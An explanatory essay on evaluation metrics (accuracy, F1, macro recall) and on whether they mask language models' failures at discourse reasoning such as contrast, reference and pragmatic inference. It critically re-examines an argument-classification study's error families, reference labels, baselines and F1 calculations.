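# Whether accuracy and F1 scores hide failures of discourse reasoning in language models

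## What do accuracy and F1 measure, and what is discourse-level reasoning?

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in response to what a user gives them. Researchers often test them on classification tasks, in which the model picks a label for each item from a short list. The researchers compare its choices with reference labels that human annotators chose beforehand, and usually report the result for the whole test set as one number, such as accuracy or F1. In argument classification, for example, the model decides whether a sentence from a debate supports a thesis, opposes it or, in some datasets, makes no argument. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) reported high scores on this task, but its review of the errors found recurring failures to resolve references, follow contrasts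 and infer unstated meaning. How far a high score rules out such failures depends on how the score is calculated.

### One confusion matrix, several scores

Suppose a model labels 100 sentences from a debate on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Annotators marked 20 as for the ban, 20 as against it and 60 as no argument. These proportions are realistic. In the abortion portion of the UKP corpus, one of the two datasets that Pietroń and colleagues used, 2,427 of 3,929 sentences are labelled "no argument". A confusion matrix compares these reference labels with the model's labels.

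| Reference label | Model: for | Model: against | Model: no argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Against | 2 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| No argument | 4 | 4 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 60 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all items, here (10 + 16 + 52) / 100, or 78%.

When one class is much larger than the others, a model can reach high accuracy by always choosing that class. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* gives the example of a pie company that wants to find tweets about its pies. Of a million tweets, 100 are about the pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. The classes in the car debate are less unbalanced, but a model that always answered "no argument" would still be 60% accurate.

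Precision and recall look at one class at a time. Precision for the class "for" is the share of the model's "for" labels that are correct: 10 of 16, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of the true "for" sentences that the model found: 10 of 20, or 50%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives the class "for" an F1 of 55.6%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. If a model labelled only one sentence "for", and did so correctly, its precision would be 100% and its recall 5%. The ordinary average of the two would be 52.5%, while F1 would be 9.5%.

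Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of items outside a class that the model correctly kept out of it. Eighty sentences are not "for", and the model wrongly labeled 6 of them "for", so its specificity for that class is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%.

| Class | Precision | Recall (sensitivity) | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 62.5% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 92.5% |
| Against | 66.7% | 80.0% | 72.7% | 90.0% |
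| No argument | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Unweighted mean | 71.9% | 72.2% | 71.6% | 87.5% |

In a task with two classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. If we treat the example as "for" against everything else, it is (50 + 92.5) / 2, or 71.3%. With three or more classes, the term usually means the unweighted mean of the class recalls, also called macro recall, which is 72.2% here. The two definitions agree when there are only two classes, because the specificity of one class is then the recall of the other.

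Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the class F1 scores, 71.6% in the example, so the 20 "for" sentences count as much as the 60 without an argument. A model that always answered "no argument" would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro F1 of 25%. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled decisions for all classes, and it equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label. Each wrong label is then a false alarm for one class and a miss for another, so pooled precision and pooled recall are equal, at 78% in the example.

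Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that researchers use two different formulas under the name macro F1. Some average the F1 scores of the classes. Others average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of those two averages, which is how the overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1. In the car debate, the second formula gives 72.1%, and the difference hardly matters. But the difference can reach 50 percentage points. Opitz and Burst construct a two-class case with 100 correct answers in each class and 10,000 errors, all mistaking one class for the other. The average of the F1 scores is 2%, while the other formula gives 50%. They recommend averaging the class F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

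Researchers often report a score without defining it or justifying their choice. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed 42 overview papers from shared tasks, which are competitions where teams run their systems on the same dataset. Only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their score, and 10.9% gave a sensible argument for choosing it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, include the class counts and the averaging rule in their list of what a report on a classifier must state.

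Accuracy depends on the class counts in the test set as well as on the model. If the same model, with the same recall in each class, were tested on a debate in which 90 of 100 sentences make no argument and the rest are split evenly between the other classes, its expected accuracy would rise from 78% to 84.5%. With classes of equal size, it would be 72.2%, which is the model's macro recall. Opitz shows that macro recall always equals the accuracy a model would have if all classes were the same size. Macro F1, unlike macro recall, can change with the class sizes, because precision in one class depends on how many items from the other classes there are to mislabel.

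F1 also combines two kinds of mistake, misses and false alarms. For each class, it equals twice the number of correct labels divided by the total number of labels for that class in the model's output and the reference. For the class "for", that is 20 / (16 + 20). The model missed ten of these sentences and raised six false alarms. F1 would be the same if it had missed six and raised ten false alarms, with ten still correct.

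All of these formulas use only pairs of labels, the correct one and the predicted one. The confusion matrix doesn't record a sentence's wording, so a sentence whose label depends on the word "but" counts exactly as much as one that says "I am in favour".

### Meaning that depends on links

*Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a discourse as a coherent, structured group of sentences. In its example, one sentence says that a woman took a train from Paris to Istanbul, and the other says that she had to attend a conference. Readers take the conference as the reason for the journey, although no word marks it as one. If the text said instead that she likes spinach, readers would see no link or start to invent one, such as a spinach shortage in France. Linguists call such links coherence relations. Some are signalled by a connective such as "because" or "although", but many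 are not. The Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of texts annotated for these relations, contains roughly 18,000 with a connective and 16,000 without.

Discourse-level reasoning is working out meaning that goes beyond the literal content of one clause and depends on links between clauses, between sentences, or between a speaker and the context. The textbook chapter *Discourse and Dialog* similarly describes understanding a discourse as recovering the relationships and references in it. In argument classification, three kinds of link can determine the label. The examples below still use the thesis that the city should ban cars from its centre.

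Referential resolution means finding what a pronoun or other referring expression stands for. When two expressions stand for the same thing, linguists call it coreference. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives the example "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school", where "Robert" and "he" are the same person. In a comment from the car debate, "Shopkeepers say the ban would ruin them. That is nonsense", the word "that" stands for the shopkeepers' prediction. The writer is rejecting an objection to the ban, so the label is "for". A model that resolved "that" to the ban would answer "against". If the dataset holds only the second sentence, there is no way to tell which reading is correct.

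Contrastive reasoning means working out which side of a construction such as "X, but Y" expresses the speaker's main point. "The ban would be a nuisance for delivery drivers, but the air would finally be fit to breathe" supports the ban. Swapping the clauses gives "The air would finally be fit to breathe, but the ban would be a nuisance for delivery drivers", which opposes it. Both versions contain the same words, so a count of favourable and unfavourable words can't separate them. Jurafsky and Martin describe a theory of text structure that distinguishes the nucleus, the part more central to the writer's purpose, from the satellite, which supports or qualifies it. In a concession with "but", the nucleus usually follows "but". "Although" marks the conceded side instead, so "The ban would be a nuisance for delivery drivers, although the air would be cleaner" leans against the ban even though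 its last clause favours it.

Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. "And how exactly is my grandmother supposed to get to her doctor?" is literally a request for information about transport, and someone who read it only that way would choose "no argument". In a debate about banning cars, most readers would hear a claim that she could not get there, and so a reason to oppose the ban. The boundary is less clear than in the other two cases because the inference rests on how people usually use such questions. A careful annotator with strict instructions might still choose "no argument".

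Many sentences in a debate can be classified without discourse-level reasoning. The label of "A car-free centre is an excellent idea", for example, is clear from the sentence alone. A test set for argument classification therefore mixes items that require discourse-level reasoning with items that don't, and accuracy on it measures that reasoning only to the extent that the items depend on it.

### Counting errors and explaining them

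A score measures how often a model makes errors. In error analysis, people collect the wrong answers, read them and sort them by cause. The two can lead to different conclusions. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a model had to name repairs in 1,500 test cases, and researchers inspected the 81 lowest-scoring cases by hand. They found that the low scores overstated the model's failures, because in a substantial fraction of these cases it had only worded its answer differently from the reference or given more or less detail.

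In other cases the analysis finds one dominant cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people, and traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. A language model classified the errors, as is now common. When a tested model failed the same question several times, this judge examined only one of the failures, and the 73% figure rests on the assumption that the others had the same cause.

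Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, turned this kind of sorting into a general procedure. A language model receives the question, any reference answer, the wrong answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists the steps that a correct solution needs, finds the first major mistake and gives that mistake a short name. Further passes group the names into broader categories. The procedure produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, including logical error, missing required element and output formatting error. The researchers left out many classification tasks because a bare label gives the analyst too little to work with. Argument classification has the same problem. When a model answers "against" to the sentence about delivery drivers and clean air, that one word doesn't show that the contrast caused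 the error, so the analyst has to infer the cause from the sentence.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested how far such inferences can be trusted for mathematical word problems, where the model at least writes out its working. A judging model sorted 1,546 failures from twelve models, and half of them showed evidence for more than one category. The program then assigned each failure the first category it matched in a fixed order. When only that order was changed, the share of failures attributed to noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

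Beesetty also asked native speakers of the eleven languages in the test to judge a sample of 179 answers. They agreed almost perfectly with the judging model on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether the failure belonged to the category just described, kappa was 0.09. A second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first on the clear cases, at 0.66, and the same judging model came close to that level once it received the people's instructions. Most of the gap therefore came from the judging model's original instructions rather than the model itself. Those instructions differed from the people's in their definition, example and form of question.

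Errors in argument classification present the same difficulty. The sentence "They call the ban progress, but who is going to pay for it?" contains a contrast, a pronoun and a rhetorical question. If a model mislabels it, an analyst could classify the error under any of the three.

### Three meanings of "hide"

The claim that accuracy and F1 hide failures of discourse reasoning can mean that a model scores high even though it fails systematically on some kind of sentence. The model in the confusion matrix above made 22 errors. Its accuracy would be 78% whether those errors were scattered over every kind of sentence or fell mostly on sentences with "but". Evidence for the claim has to show both that the failure is systematic and that it barely affects the score.

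Another criticism is that the score ranks models in the wrong order. The ranking depends on the metric, even when discourse isn't at issue. Opitz recomputed the results of a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets, in which the organisers ranked 37 teams by macro recall. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall also varied much less between classes, from 64.0% to 69.8%, compared with 51.4% to 87.8% for one of the two joint winners.

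F1 in particular can reward a model for always giving the same answer. Suppose half of a set of medical notes contain an error. A model that flags every note has perfect recall and 50% precision, so its F1 is 66.7%, even though it doesn't distinguish faulty notes from sound ones. A model that flags 60% of the faulty notes and clears 80% of the sound ones has the same F1. Their balanced accuracy differs, at 50% for the first model and 70% for the second. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found that this happens in practice. Among 15 models, those with the highest F1 were typically the worst at getting both notes right in a pair of near-identical notes. To show that a ranking is wrong in this way, a researcher needs a second measure that more plausibly captures the ability being tested.

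Finally, "hide" can simply mean that the score does not identify what went wrong. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 75% accuracy, whose failures could be random or systematic, recoverable or catastrophic. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, add that accuracy combines wrong answers with responses that never reached a usable answer, for instance because the model hit a length limit. Raising the limit may fix that kind of response, but it would not help a model that misunderstood the question.

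This last complaint applies to every aggregate score, because a single number cannot identify causes. It is also the weakest of the three complaints, because a study can establish it just by listing kinds of error. The study does not have to show that any of these errors is more frequent than the score would lead a reader to expect, or that a better measure would rank the models differently.

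## Are the errors in the argument classification study failures of reasoning?

Pietroń and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DS70B (a version of Llama 3.3 fine-tuned with DeepSeek R1) into families named after a supposed cause, such as a misread contrast, an unresolved pronoun or a missed irony. They counted an answer as an error whenever it differed from the reference label. But the label may be wrong, or the sentence may not contain enough information to infer it. The model may also have erred for a reason other than the one the family is named after.

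### Wrong and debatable labels

Pietroń and colleagues ran a small pilot on the abortion sentences to see how often the reference label was wrong. With one of their four prompts, GPT-5.2's label differed from the reference label on 442 of about 2,000 sentences. One annotator relabeled all 442 and marked the borderline ones.

| | Borderline | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 205 | 237 | 442 |
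| New label matches the model | 83 | 4 | 87 |
| New label matches neither side | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Annotator kept the reference label | 115 | 231 | 346 |
| Still an error by the model | 122 | 233 | 355 |

The new labels matched the model's answers in about a fifth of the disagreements, leaving 355 errors. With these labels, accuracy on these sentences would rise from 77.9% to 82.2%. If borderline sentences never counted against the model, only the 233 clear errors would remain, and accuracy would be 88.3%.

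The annotator reviewed only sentences where GPT-5.2 disagreed with the reference label, so this correction could only raise the model's accuracy. Some of the 1,556 sentences where the two agreed are presumably mislabelled too, and correcting those labels would turn answers scored as right into errors. Among the clear disagreements, the annotator changed 2.5% of the reference labels. The same rate among the agreements would lower accuracy to 80.3%, and a rate of 5.6% would cancel the gain. Pietroń and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they expect fewer borderline cases among the agreements. They also call the pilot limited and its results not statistically significant. They do not state whether the annotator could see the two competing labels.

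People also disagree about such sentences. Seven crowd workers labelled each sentence of the UKP corpus, and two experts in argument mining supplied labels for comparison. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) reports an average kappa of 0.72 between experts and crowd, with topics ranging from 0.58 for the death penalty to 0.89 for school uniforms. If both groups used the three labels in the proportions of the full dataset, they agreed on about 76% of the sentences on the death penalty and 94% of those on uniforms.

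With the prompt from the pilot, GPT-5.2 matched the reference labels on 86.2% of the sentences on uniforms and 78.8% of those on the death penalty. It falls clearly short of the experts on uniforms. On the death penalty, it agrees with the crowd about as often as the experts do, so many of the answers counted as errors there may be disagreements that an expert would also have had. Errors on the death penalty are also the most lopsided in the study, with 43.2% of them being neutral sentences that a model labelled as arguments against the death penalty. Pietroń and colleagues suspect a bias from the training data. They may be right, but such a bias is hard to identify on a topic where people agree so poorly on the labels.

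*Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2025) found far more serious flaws in other benchmarks. For this audit, two researchers reviewed every item in three tests of social reasoning. They found flaws in 576 of the 1,954 questions (29.5%) in SocialIQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. In 361 cases the flaw concerned meaning, for example because the question didn't make clear who had done what.

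OpenAI's o1 scored 80% on the full set and 92% on the 1,378 questions without flaws. It therefore made roughly 390 errors, about 110 of them on sound questions, so about seven in ten of its errors were on flawed questions. Unlike the pilot on abortion, this audit also covered the questions that the models got right.

Bad questions did not explain all the errors, however. Mousavi and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each sound question in five ways, and all five models' scores shifted. They take this as a sign that the models depend on surface wording. They checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the shift may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. The models they tested, from GPT-3 to o1, are also old by now.

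### The same count, different error rates

The largest group of errors in the argument study, 6,876 in total, is on sentences that mark a contrast with words such as "but", "however" or "although". Another 1,291 are on sentences with inference words such as "because" or "since". Pietroń and colleagues do not report how many sentences of either kind the models labelled correctly, so readers cannot tell whether these sentences are harder than others.

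Suppose a model mislabels 200 of 1,000 sentences, and 60 of those contain "but". To interpret the 60, we need to know how many of the 1,000 contain "but".

| Sentences with "but" | Error rate with "but" | Error rate without "but" |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 16% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 12% | 28% |

Whether 60 errors in sentences containing "but" show a problem depends on how many such sentences the model was given. If there were 120, the model has a serious problem with the word. If there were 300, the word makes no difference, and if there were 500, it is associated with fewer errors.

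Pietroń and colleagues do not state how many errors they sorted either, but their appendix lists the accuracy of every run. Over the eight UKP topics, the three models made about 52,700 errors across all four prompts and about 13,300 with the pilot's prompt alone. The families look very different depending on which total applies.

| Family | Errors | Share, all four prompts | Share, pilot's prompt only |
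|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 6,876 | 13% | 52% |
| Literal reading of facts | 2,030 | 4% | 15% |
| Counterfactuals and irony | 1,392 | 3% | 10% |
| Inference words | 1,291 | 2% | 10% |
| Reference | 433 | 1% | 3% |
| All ten families | 15,437 | 29% | 116% |

Pietroń and colleagues write that most errors came from a failure to handle complex sentence structure, but neither error total fits their analysis well. If the total covers all four prompts, the three families they list under that heading (contrast, inference words and reference) would make up only 16% of the errors, and more than two thirds of the errors would belong to no family. If it covers only the single prompt, the three families would make up 65%, but the ten families together would contain more errors than the models made, so some errors must have been counted more than once.

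Whether contrast is a weakness also depends on which total is used. The models got about 23% of their answers wrong on either basis. If the count covers all four prompts, 13% of the sentences in the corpus would need to contain a contrast word for sentences with a contrast to have that same error rate. That is believable for web pages about controversial topics, and it would mean that contrast, the largest family, poses no special difficulty. If the count covers only one prompt, the share would need to be 52%, which is hard to believe, so the error rate on contrasts would be well above average. The corpus is public, and a simple word search would narrow the question down considerably.

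### Sentences without their context

The reference family raises a different problem, because every UKP prompt shows the model only one sentence and a thesis. Pietroń and colleagues attribute some errors to a lost reference, including one on a sentence that begins "That's because pulling a gun out and shooting back" and goes on to say that this only makes a mass shooting worse. They write that the models read such statements in isolation instead of linking the pronoun to its target. But the models were given no surrounding text, and no reader could find the target of "that" in the sentence alone.

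DS70B's answer to this sentence may still be a real mistake. Someone who thinks that shooting back makes things worse probably favours stricter gun laws, which matches the reference label, but DS70B answered "against". A reader can infer the speaker's position without knowing what "that" refers to, so the mistake would be about what the remark implies about gun laws. It would therefore belong under pragmatic inference, if it belongs in any category.

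The annotators may have had more context than the models. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the corpus, describes collecting up to 50 web pages per topic and splitting them into sentences. The annotators then saw brief instructions, the topic, a list of sentences and a multiple-choice form. If a list kept the order of the original page, the annotators could find what "that" referred to in the line above, and the models could not. If a list mixed sentences from different places, the annotators had to guess from the same fragment as the models, and their label is less trustworthy. In both cases, the error is poor evidence that a model cannot resolve references.

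Mousavi and colleagues measured how such missing context can affect scores. In ToMi, a test of what the characters in a story believe, researchers usually ask the model each question separately, while people work through all the questions about a story in order. When the models also received the earlier questions and their own earlier answers, o1's score rose from 86% to 91% and GPT-3.5's from 73% to 84%, but the other three models lost two or three points.

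In another family of errors, the model brought in ideas that are common in public debate but absent from the sentence. Pietroń and colleagues count 1,146 of these errors. But the prompt they used for the pilot begins "In the context of the ongoing public debate", so a model that drew on the wider debate was following that prompt.

### Does the explanation fit the errors?

Pietroń and colleagues attribute the contrast errors to the model relying on the first clause and ignoring the one after "but". That should mainly make the model confuse "for" with "against". But in 4,342 of the 6,876 cases (63%), the model labelled the sentence an argument when the annotators had found none. Relying on the first clause can produce that error only if the first clause looks like an argument and the rest of the sentence retracts it.

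The same error is common in sentences of every kind. On abortion, with the pilot's prompt, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 78.0% and a macro recall of 81.5%. If its recall was equal for the "for" and "against" sentences, about three quarters of its errors were neutral sentences that it took for arguments. The same calculation gives about 60% for DS70B and 40% for gpt-oss-120b. A share of 63% among the contrast errors is therefore not unusual. Many of the contrast errors may simply reflect a general tendency to take neutral sentences for arguments, in sentences that happen to contain "but".

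That tendency may come from differing definitions of an argument. The corpus defines a claim as "a span of text expressing evidence or reasoning" that people can use to support or oppose the topic. By this definition, an opinion without evidence or reasoning is arguably not an argument. None of the prompts includes this definition, and one even calls the sentence "the argument" before asking whether it is for the thesis, against it or neutral.

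GPT-5.2 averaged 73.5% with that prompt and 80.0% with one that asked whether the sentence was an argument at all. The prompts also state the thesis differently and ask for a different form of answer, so the word "argument" may not account for the whole gap. But the sentences, and the discourse reasoning they required, were the same. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that telling models to look for arguments leads them to over-interpret.

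Two examples in their paper do not fit their explanations. In one, the speakers say they strongly support the second amendment but want to keep guns out of the wrong hands. According to the code beside the example, the reference label is "against" stricter gun laws and gpt-oss-120b answered "no argument". Pietroń and colleagues read the sentence as supporting regulation, which contradicts the label. A model that relied on the first clause would have answered "against" and been scored as correct.

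The other example is a denial that lower murder rates in places without the death penalty prove that deterrence fails. This is an argument for the death penalty, yet the reference label in the code is "against". Pietroń and colleagues believe that DS70B, which answered "no argument", overlooked the last negation. If it had overlooked that negation, it would have read the sentence as an argument against the death penalty, and its answer would again have matched the label. Both codes may be misprints. If they are not, at least one of the labels is wrong, and the proposed cause does not explain either answer.

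### Who sorted the errors, and how

Pietroń and colleagues do not say who sorted the errors into families, by what rules, or whether a program did part of the work. They also do not report whether two people would have sorted the same error the same way. Beesetty's experiment with mathematical word problems suggests how much such rules can matter.

One family of errors may partly reflect a technical fault. It contains 2,030 cases in which a model labelled a factual statement "no argument" although the annotators read it as an argument. Gpt-oss-120b made about 1,222 of these errors, and Pietroń and colleagues conclude that it struggles with implied meaning. But in two runs with the pilot's prompt, it scored 59.2% on nuclear energy and 58.1% on school uniforms, about what a program that always answered "no argument" would have scored (59.2% and 57.6%). With the other prompts, it scored between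 74% and 86% on these topics.

The two runs produced about 2,700 errors. Nearly all were arguments that the model labelled "no argument", the kind of error that belongs to this family. Pietroń and colleagues do not mention leaving these runs out. They quote two sentences from the debate on school uniforms to illustrate the model's literal reading of facts and its trouble with rhetorical questions, but do not say which prompt produced the answers.

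Automated sorting would at least make the rules for classifying errors explicit. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used an automated procedure, ErrorMap, to sort models' errors on MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning. About 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. The models had miscalculated, miscounted or left out something the question required. So even on a test built to require reasoning, a wrong answer is weak evidence that reasoning failed.

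To check ErrorMap's categories, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked a second language model to choose between the assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is an easy test because a random alternative will often be plainly wrong, and it does not show that the second model would have picked the same category out of all 17. ErrorMap also examines only wrong answers, so it lacks the same denominator as the argument study.

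### What a sound analysis would need

Some of the findings do not depend on the families. By the annotator's judgement, GPT-5.2 made real errors on about 18% of the abortion sentences, or 12% without the borderline cases. The tendency to read neutral sentences as arguments can be seen by comparing the labels directly, although the definition of an argument may explain part of it. The examples also make it plausible that models sometimes mislabel a sentence because they miss a rhetorical question or an implied criticism. It is still unclear how often this happens, or whether it is more common than other mistakes.

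A fairly small study could answer this question for contrast. A researcher could draw 400 sentences with a contrast word from the UKP corpus and 400 without one, matched for topic, length and reference label. Matching is needed because some models make more errors on neutral sentences, and because sentences with "but" tend to be longer. Two people who see neither the model's answers nor the reference labels would then relabel all 800 sentences, including those the model got right. If the model mislabelled 30% of the sentences with a contrast word and 20% of the others, the ten-point difference would be more than three times its standard error. A similar study of pronouns would need to show the preceding sentences to both the people and the model.

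Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about the cause, because sentences with a contrast may be harder in ways that matching can't remove. To test the contrast itself, a researcher has to change only that, for instance by swapping the clauses around "but", and check whether the model's label changes when the meaning does.

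## How can a score stay high while one kind of sentence is misread?

Suppose a model really does misread most sentences with "but". How much this lowers its accuracy depends on how common such sentences are in the test set, because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the slices, each weighted by its share of the items. For a single slice and everything outside it:

A = w × a + (1 − w) × b

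Here A is the overall accuracy, w the slice's share of the test set, a the accuracy on the slice and b the accuracy on the rest. If "but" appears in 5% of the sentences, and a model gets 33% of those and 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 91.9%. GPT-5.2 also averaged 91.9% on Args.me, the second dataset Pietroń and colleagues used, which contains arguments from debate portals labelled as for or against a thesis.

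### How low can a slice go?

The formula also gives a lower limit for the slice. The accuracy on the rest can't exceed 100%, so b is at most 1, and rearranging gives:

a ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / w

The limit applies when every error falls inside the slice. The table shows the limit calculated from GPT-5.2's average accuracy on Args.me (91.9%) and UKP (78.0%).

| Slice's share of the test set | Lowest slice accuracy if A = 91.9% | Lowest slice accuracy if A = 78.0% |
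|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 0% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 83.8% | 56.0% |

A model with 91.9% accuracy could get every item wrong in a slice of up to 8.1% of the test set. If a slice makes up a fifth of the set, the model must get at least 59.5% of it right. A high score therefore rules out a large failure on a common kind of sentence, but it is almost no evidence of how well the model reads a rare kind.

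A score of 78.0% rules out much less. If contrast words occur in 13% of the UKP sentences, the share at which contrast would pose no special difficulty, a model could misread every sentence containing one and still reach that score. If they occur in 52%, the model must have labelled at least 58% of those sentences correctly.

The true limit is usually higher than the one the formula gives, because some errors fall outside the slice, including those caused by wrong reference labels. If accuracy outside the slice is 95%, a model with 91.9% accuracy overall must be right on 79.5% of a slice that makes up 20% of the examples, rather than the 59.5% the formula gives. Wrong labels inside the slice instead make the model's reading look worse than it is.

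The formula also shows why a drop on a small slice is easy to miss. On a test of 2,000 sentences, an accuracy of 91.9% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. A model would have to lose 12 points on a 5% slice to lower its overall accuracy by that much. The overall score can also rise while accuracy on the slice falls. If a new version of a model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on ordinary sentences but lowers it from 70% to 50% on the 5% slice, overall accuracy rises from 89.0% to 89.9%.

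### What a constant answer scores

A score is high only relative to what a program could get without reading the sentences. "No argument" is the reference label of 14,353 of the 25,492 UKP sentences, so a program that always gave this answer would have an accuracy of 56.3%. Its F1 would be 72.0% for that class and zero for the other two, so its macro F1 would be 24.0%.

Pietroń and colleagues instead compare their models with random guessing, which gives 33.3% on UKP. The choice of baseline matters most for the weaker models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 53.5%, well above random guessing but below the constant answer. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.4%, 32 points above guessing but only 9 above the constant answer.

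Args.me has two labels, and the study uses a baseline of 50%. But 74.5% of the arguments from Debatepedia, one of the three debate portals the study used, support their thesis, so a program that always answered "for" would score 74.5% on them. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than that with all four prompts, between 69.5% and 74.2%.

Both Llama models had a higher macro F1 than they would have had by always giving the same answer. The 3B model averaged about 46% across its runs on UKP, nearly twice the score of a constant answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 64% and 72% on Debatepedia, where always answering "for" would give 43%.

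Macro F1 gives small classes as much weight as large ones, but this does little for a kind of sentence that is spread across the classes. If 5% of the sentences in every class contain "but", those sentences get 5% of the weight, just as in accuracy. A kind of sentence does gain weight if it occurs only in a small class. On the abortion topic, 21% of the sentences are "against", so rhetorical questions that all belonged to this class would count about 1.6 times as much in macro recall as in accuracy. If they made up 2% of all sentences, they would still get only slightly more than 3% of the weight.

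### Averages over prompts

The scores in the study's summary are averages over four wordings of the same task. On Debatepedia, Llama 3.1 70B had accuracies of 88.3%, 90.2%, 90.5% and 58.7%, which average to 81.9%. The model did considerably better than that average with the first three wordings, and with the fourth it did worse than it would have by always answering "for".

The accuracy and macro recall of the fourth run imply that the model labeled about half of the supporting arguments "against" but got 83% of the opposing ones right. The prompt for that run gives a short version of the task and asks for a single letter, F or A. The answer format alone can't explain the errors, because the model did well with the second prompt, which also asks for a letter. Harder discourse reasoning can't explain them either, because the arguments were the same in all four runs.

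Pietroń and colleagues note that the fourth prompt was unstable on Args.me, but they keep it in the average. Over all three portals, GPT-5.2's average is about 12 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B's with all four prompts, and about 6 points higher without the fourth. The standard error of 2.1 points they report for Llama doesn't show this problem, because they averaged over the prompts before measuring the variation between portals.

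The same thing happened at the top of the UKP ranking, where GPT-5.2 averaged 78.0% and gpt-oss-120b 77.2%. The gpt-oss-120b average covers 32 runs, including the two in which the model answered "no argument" almost every time. If we leave out those two combinations of topic and prompt for both models, gpt-oss-120b leads by 78.8% to 77.8%.

### A missing quarter of the F1 score

Some of the F1 scores in the study are inconsistent. The summary table gives Llama 3.3 70B an F1 of 53.7 on UKP, but the paper's comparison with earlier studies gives it 71.6. The summary table gives GPT-5.2 an F1 of 61.0 on Args.me, but the individual runs in the appendix average 91.4.

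| Model and dataset | F1 in the summary | F1 elsewhere in the paper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, UKP | 53.7 | 71.6 | 0.75 |
| DS70B, UKP | 55.9 | 74.6 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b, UKP | 54.8 | 73.1 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b, UKP | 74.6 | 74.6 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, UKP | 77.3 | 77.3 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, Args.me | 61.0 | 91.4 | 0.67 |

The ratios suggest that the scoring program may have counted an extra class with an F1 of zero. It would then have divided the sum of three F1 scores by four for UKP, which has three classes, and the sum of two by three for Args.me, which has two. For Llama 3.3 70B, three classes with an average F1 of 71.6 add up to 214.8, and a quarter of that is exactly 53.7.

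The extra class probably came from answers that the program couldn't read as one of the permitted labels. It may have recorded such an answer as a separate label, which never matches a reference label. The appendix lists the unreadable answers for every run, and they fit this explanation. Gpt-oss-120b had none on UKP, and its F1 was not lowered. Gpt-oss-20b had one among about 102,000 answers, and its F1 is a quarter too low. Two versions of Llama 70B, when asked to reason step by step on Args.me, had similar accuracies of 75.8% and 76.6%. Version 3.1 gave two unreadable answers and has an F1 of 50.4, while version 3.3 gave none and has an F1 of 76.4.

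GPT-5.2's F1 on UKP is not reduced, even though the appendix lists unreadable answers for it. This apparent exception may have arisen because the researchers removed the affected sentences before scoring. In each of those runs, the number of unreadable answers is exactly twice the number of sentences missing from the sample of 2,000, so each removed sentence may have been counted twice, once for the label and once for a follow-up question about certainty. On Args.me, one GPT-5.2 run lists ten unreadable answers but is missing only four sentences, so at least one sentence with an unreadable answer seems to have stayed in. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and only the scoring code could confirm it.

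The two definitions of macro F1 don't explain the gap. The appendix gives Llama 3.3 70B an average precision of 65.8% and an average recall of 75.3% on abortion with the second prompt. Taking the harmonic mean of those averages would raise the F1 from the published 65.8% to 70.2%, whereas the scores in the summary are too low. The choice of definition could still affect comparisons with older work. Opitz lists a 2017 paper by the argument-mining researchers Stab and Gurevych among those that use the harmonic mean of the averages. When comparing their results with earlier studies, Pietroń and colleagues also list 57.7 as the F1 of BERT, an older language model, but elsewhere in the paper they call the same number its precision.

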